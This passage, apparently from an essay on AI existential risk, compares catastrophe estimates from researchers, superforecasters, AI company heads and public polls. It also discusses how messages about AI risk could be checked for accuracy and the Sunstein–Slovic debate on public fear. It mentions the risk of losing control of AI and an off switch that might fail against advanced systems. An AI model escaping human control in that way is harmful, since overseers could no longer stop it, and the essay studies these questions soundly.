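The second test requires a figure that people ought to move towards. *The Economics of p(doom)*, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* and the Harvard study of a book-talk audience offer several candidates. The table compares them with two estimates from members of the public.

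| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts worried about AI | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
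| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in interviews | "P(doom)", the chance of an AI catastrophe | About 10–25% |
| About 570 Americans, informal poll, 2024 | AI causes extinction or substantial disempowerment | Median about 11% |
| Harvard audience before a talk, 2026 | The same, if development went ahead unimpeded | Median 50% |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the Metaculus figure and the company heads' estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the figures for the worried experts and the sceptics, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the researchers' figures.

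The Americans in the 2024 poll put the risk at about twice the researchers' median, but that doesn't make them wrong, because many of these estimates aren't directly comparable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that experts often give no time frame, that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power, and that the estimates depend on assumptions about how AI develops and how institutions respond.

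The adversarial collaboration removed most of these differences by bringing together 22 people who disagreed to answer the same question with the same deadline. The worried group's estimate was still 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. They were closer on a looser question, whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when and how badly things would go wrong.

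Checking who has been right before can't settle whether these messages are accurate. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. AI experts know more about the technology, but some chose the subject because AI worried them, and company heads have products to sell.

The same survey can be used to argue that a message informs people or misleads them. In the survey of 1,321 researchers, the mean estimate was 16.2% and the median was 5%. If a warning raised readers' average estimate from 11% to 14%, a campaigner who treats the mean as correct would say that it made them more accurate, while a critic who prefers the median would say that it misled them.

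### Measuring accuracy as well as persuasion

The message experiments on AI by Trippenbach, Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and their colleagues measured preferences or changes in belief. None compared readers' estimates with an expert benchmark before and after the message. The 2024 poll comes closest, though it was not designed to. Its appeal to expert opinion was the least successful argument from a campaigner's point of view, but it moved readers towards the researchers' median.

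A better experiment would use questions whose answers will become known. Researchers could show a message about AI's progress to a random half of a sample of the public, ask everyone for forecasts, and later check which half was more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has questions closer to the subject of control, such as whether a major government will restrict the release of a model.

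Those results would need careful reading, because people can be too cautious about one thing and too alarmed about another. On these figures, the public expects slower AI progress than experts do, but the Americans in the 2024 poll gave a higher chance of catastrophe than the typical researcher did. Showing people how fast AI is improving might well correct their expectations about progress but raise their estimate of catastrophe further.

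### Saying how uncertain the estimates are

The UN panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control. It says it is not predicting one and that uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. Tucker and colleagues object that "no reliable estimate" only sounds neutral, and that the panel uses it to justify concern about a contested risk when corporate liability would be reason enough to act. They have a point about the law, since a court can make OpenAI pay for a break-in without estimating the chance of extinction. But that doesn't mean the panel should have given a number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists how to assess loss-of-control risk as a subject for research, so the methods for producing a good estimate do not exist yet.

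Saying only that nobody knows can also mislead. A reader who hears that experts' estimates run from zero to 99% may settle on the middle, although half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance at 5% or less. "Experts say 5%" misleads by hiding the many who gave far higher figures. A campaigner could instead report the survey result, say that some researchers put the chance much higher, and add that nobody has a reliable way to decide between the estimates. Nobody has tested whether this message persuades.

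### Whether officials should discount public fear

An older dispute concerns what officials should do when the public and the experts disagree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed it in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Paul Slovic's essays. He begins with the US Environmental Protection Agency's comparison of public and expert rankings of health risks in the late 1980s. The public's top concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the agency's experts did not rank at all. The experts ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, high, while the public put it near the bottom.

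Sunstein thinks the public was mostly mistaken. People judge a risk to be greater when an example comes easily to mind, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. Politicians then respond to the fear and spend money in the wrong places. He concludes that the law should usually follow statistics on "actual risk, not perceived risk."

Slovic argued that lay people have their own rational way of judging risk, which considers consent and fairness as well as deaths. They may know that driving kills more people than nuclear power and still call nuclear power riskier, because those who live beside a reactor never agreed to the danger or because it falls unfairly on them and their children. In 2006 Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues extended this idea in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's later book. They argued that people's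 beliefs about danger follow their ideas of a good society, so officials who dismiss a fear as a mistake may be overruling citizens' values without admitting it. Sunstein replied that cultural loyalties are often just another reason people get the facts wrong.

Much of the dispute depends on whether a particular fear rests on a factual error. Anyone can look up how many people die from tornadoes or asthma, but AI catastrophe has no such record, so Sunstein's rule gives officials much less to follow. They could use expert estimates, but the results would vary enormously. If a catastrophe meant the death of all 8 billion people, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would imply about 10 million expected deaths, and the worried experts' estimate of 20% would imply 1.6 billion. Even the lower figure is too high for officials to dismiss the danger on statistical grounds.

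An official therefore can't tell a voter who puts the risk at 11% that she is mistaken, but he can correct her on things people can check, such as whether an AI system has a single plug. Sunstein's point about memorable examples also applies. The Hugging Face incident may lead some people to overestimate today's danger, while others may neglect the risk of extinction because nothing like it has ever happened.

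The objections about consent and fairness depend much less on the estimate of the risk. Someone who accepts the sceptics' 0.12% can still think it wrong for a few companies to impose that risk on everyone without asking, and someone who accepts 20% might tolerate the risk for the sake of curing diseases. Deferring to the public also has limits. Most voters want a guaranteed off switch, and a government could require one, but if the switch did not work against the systems people fear most, the law would make people feel safer than they were.
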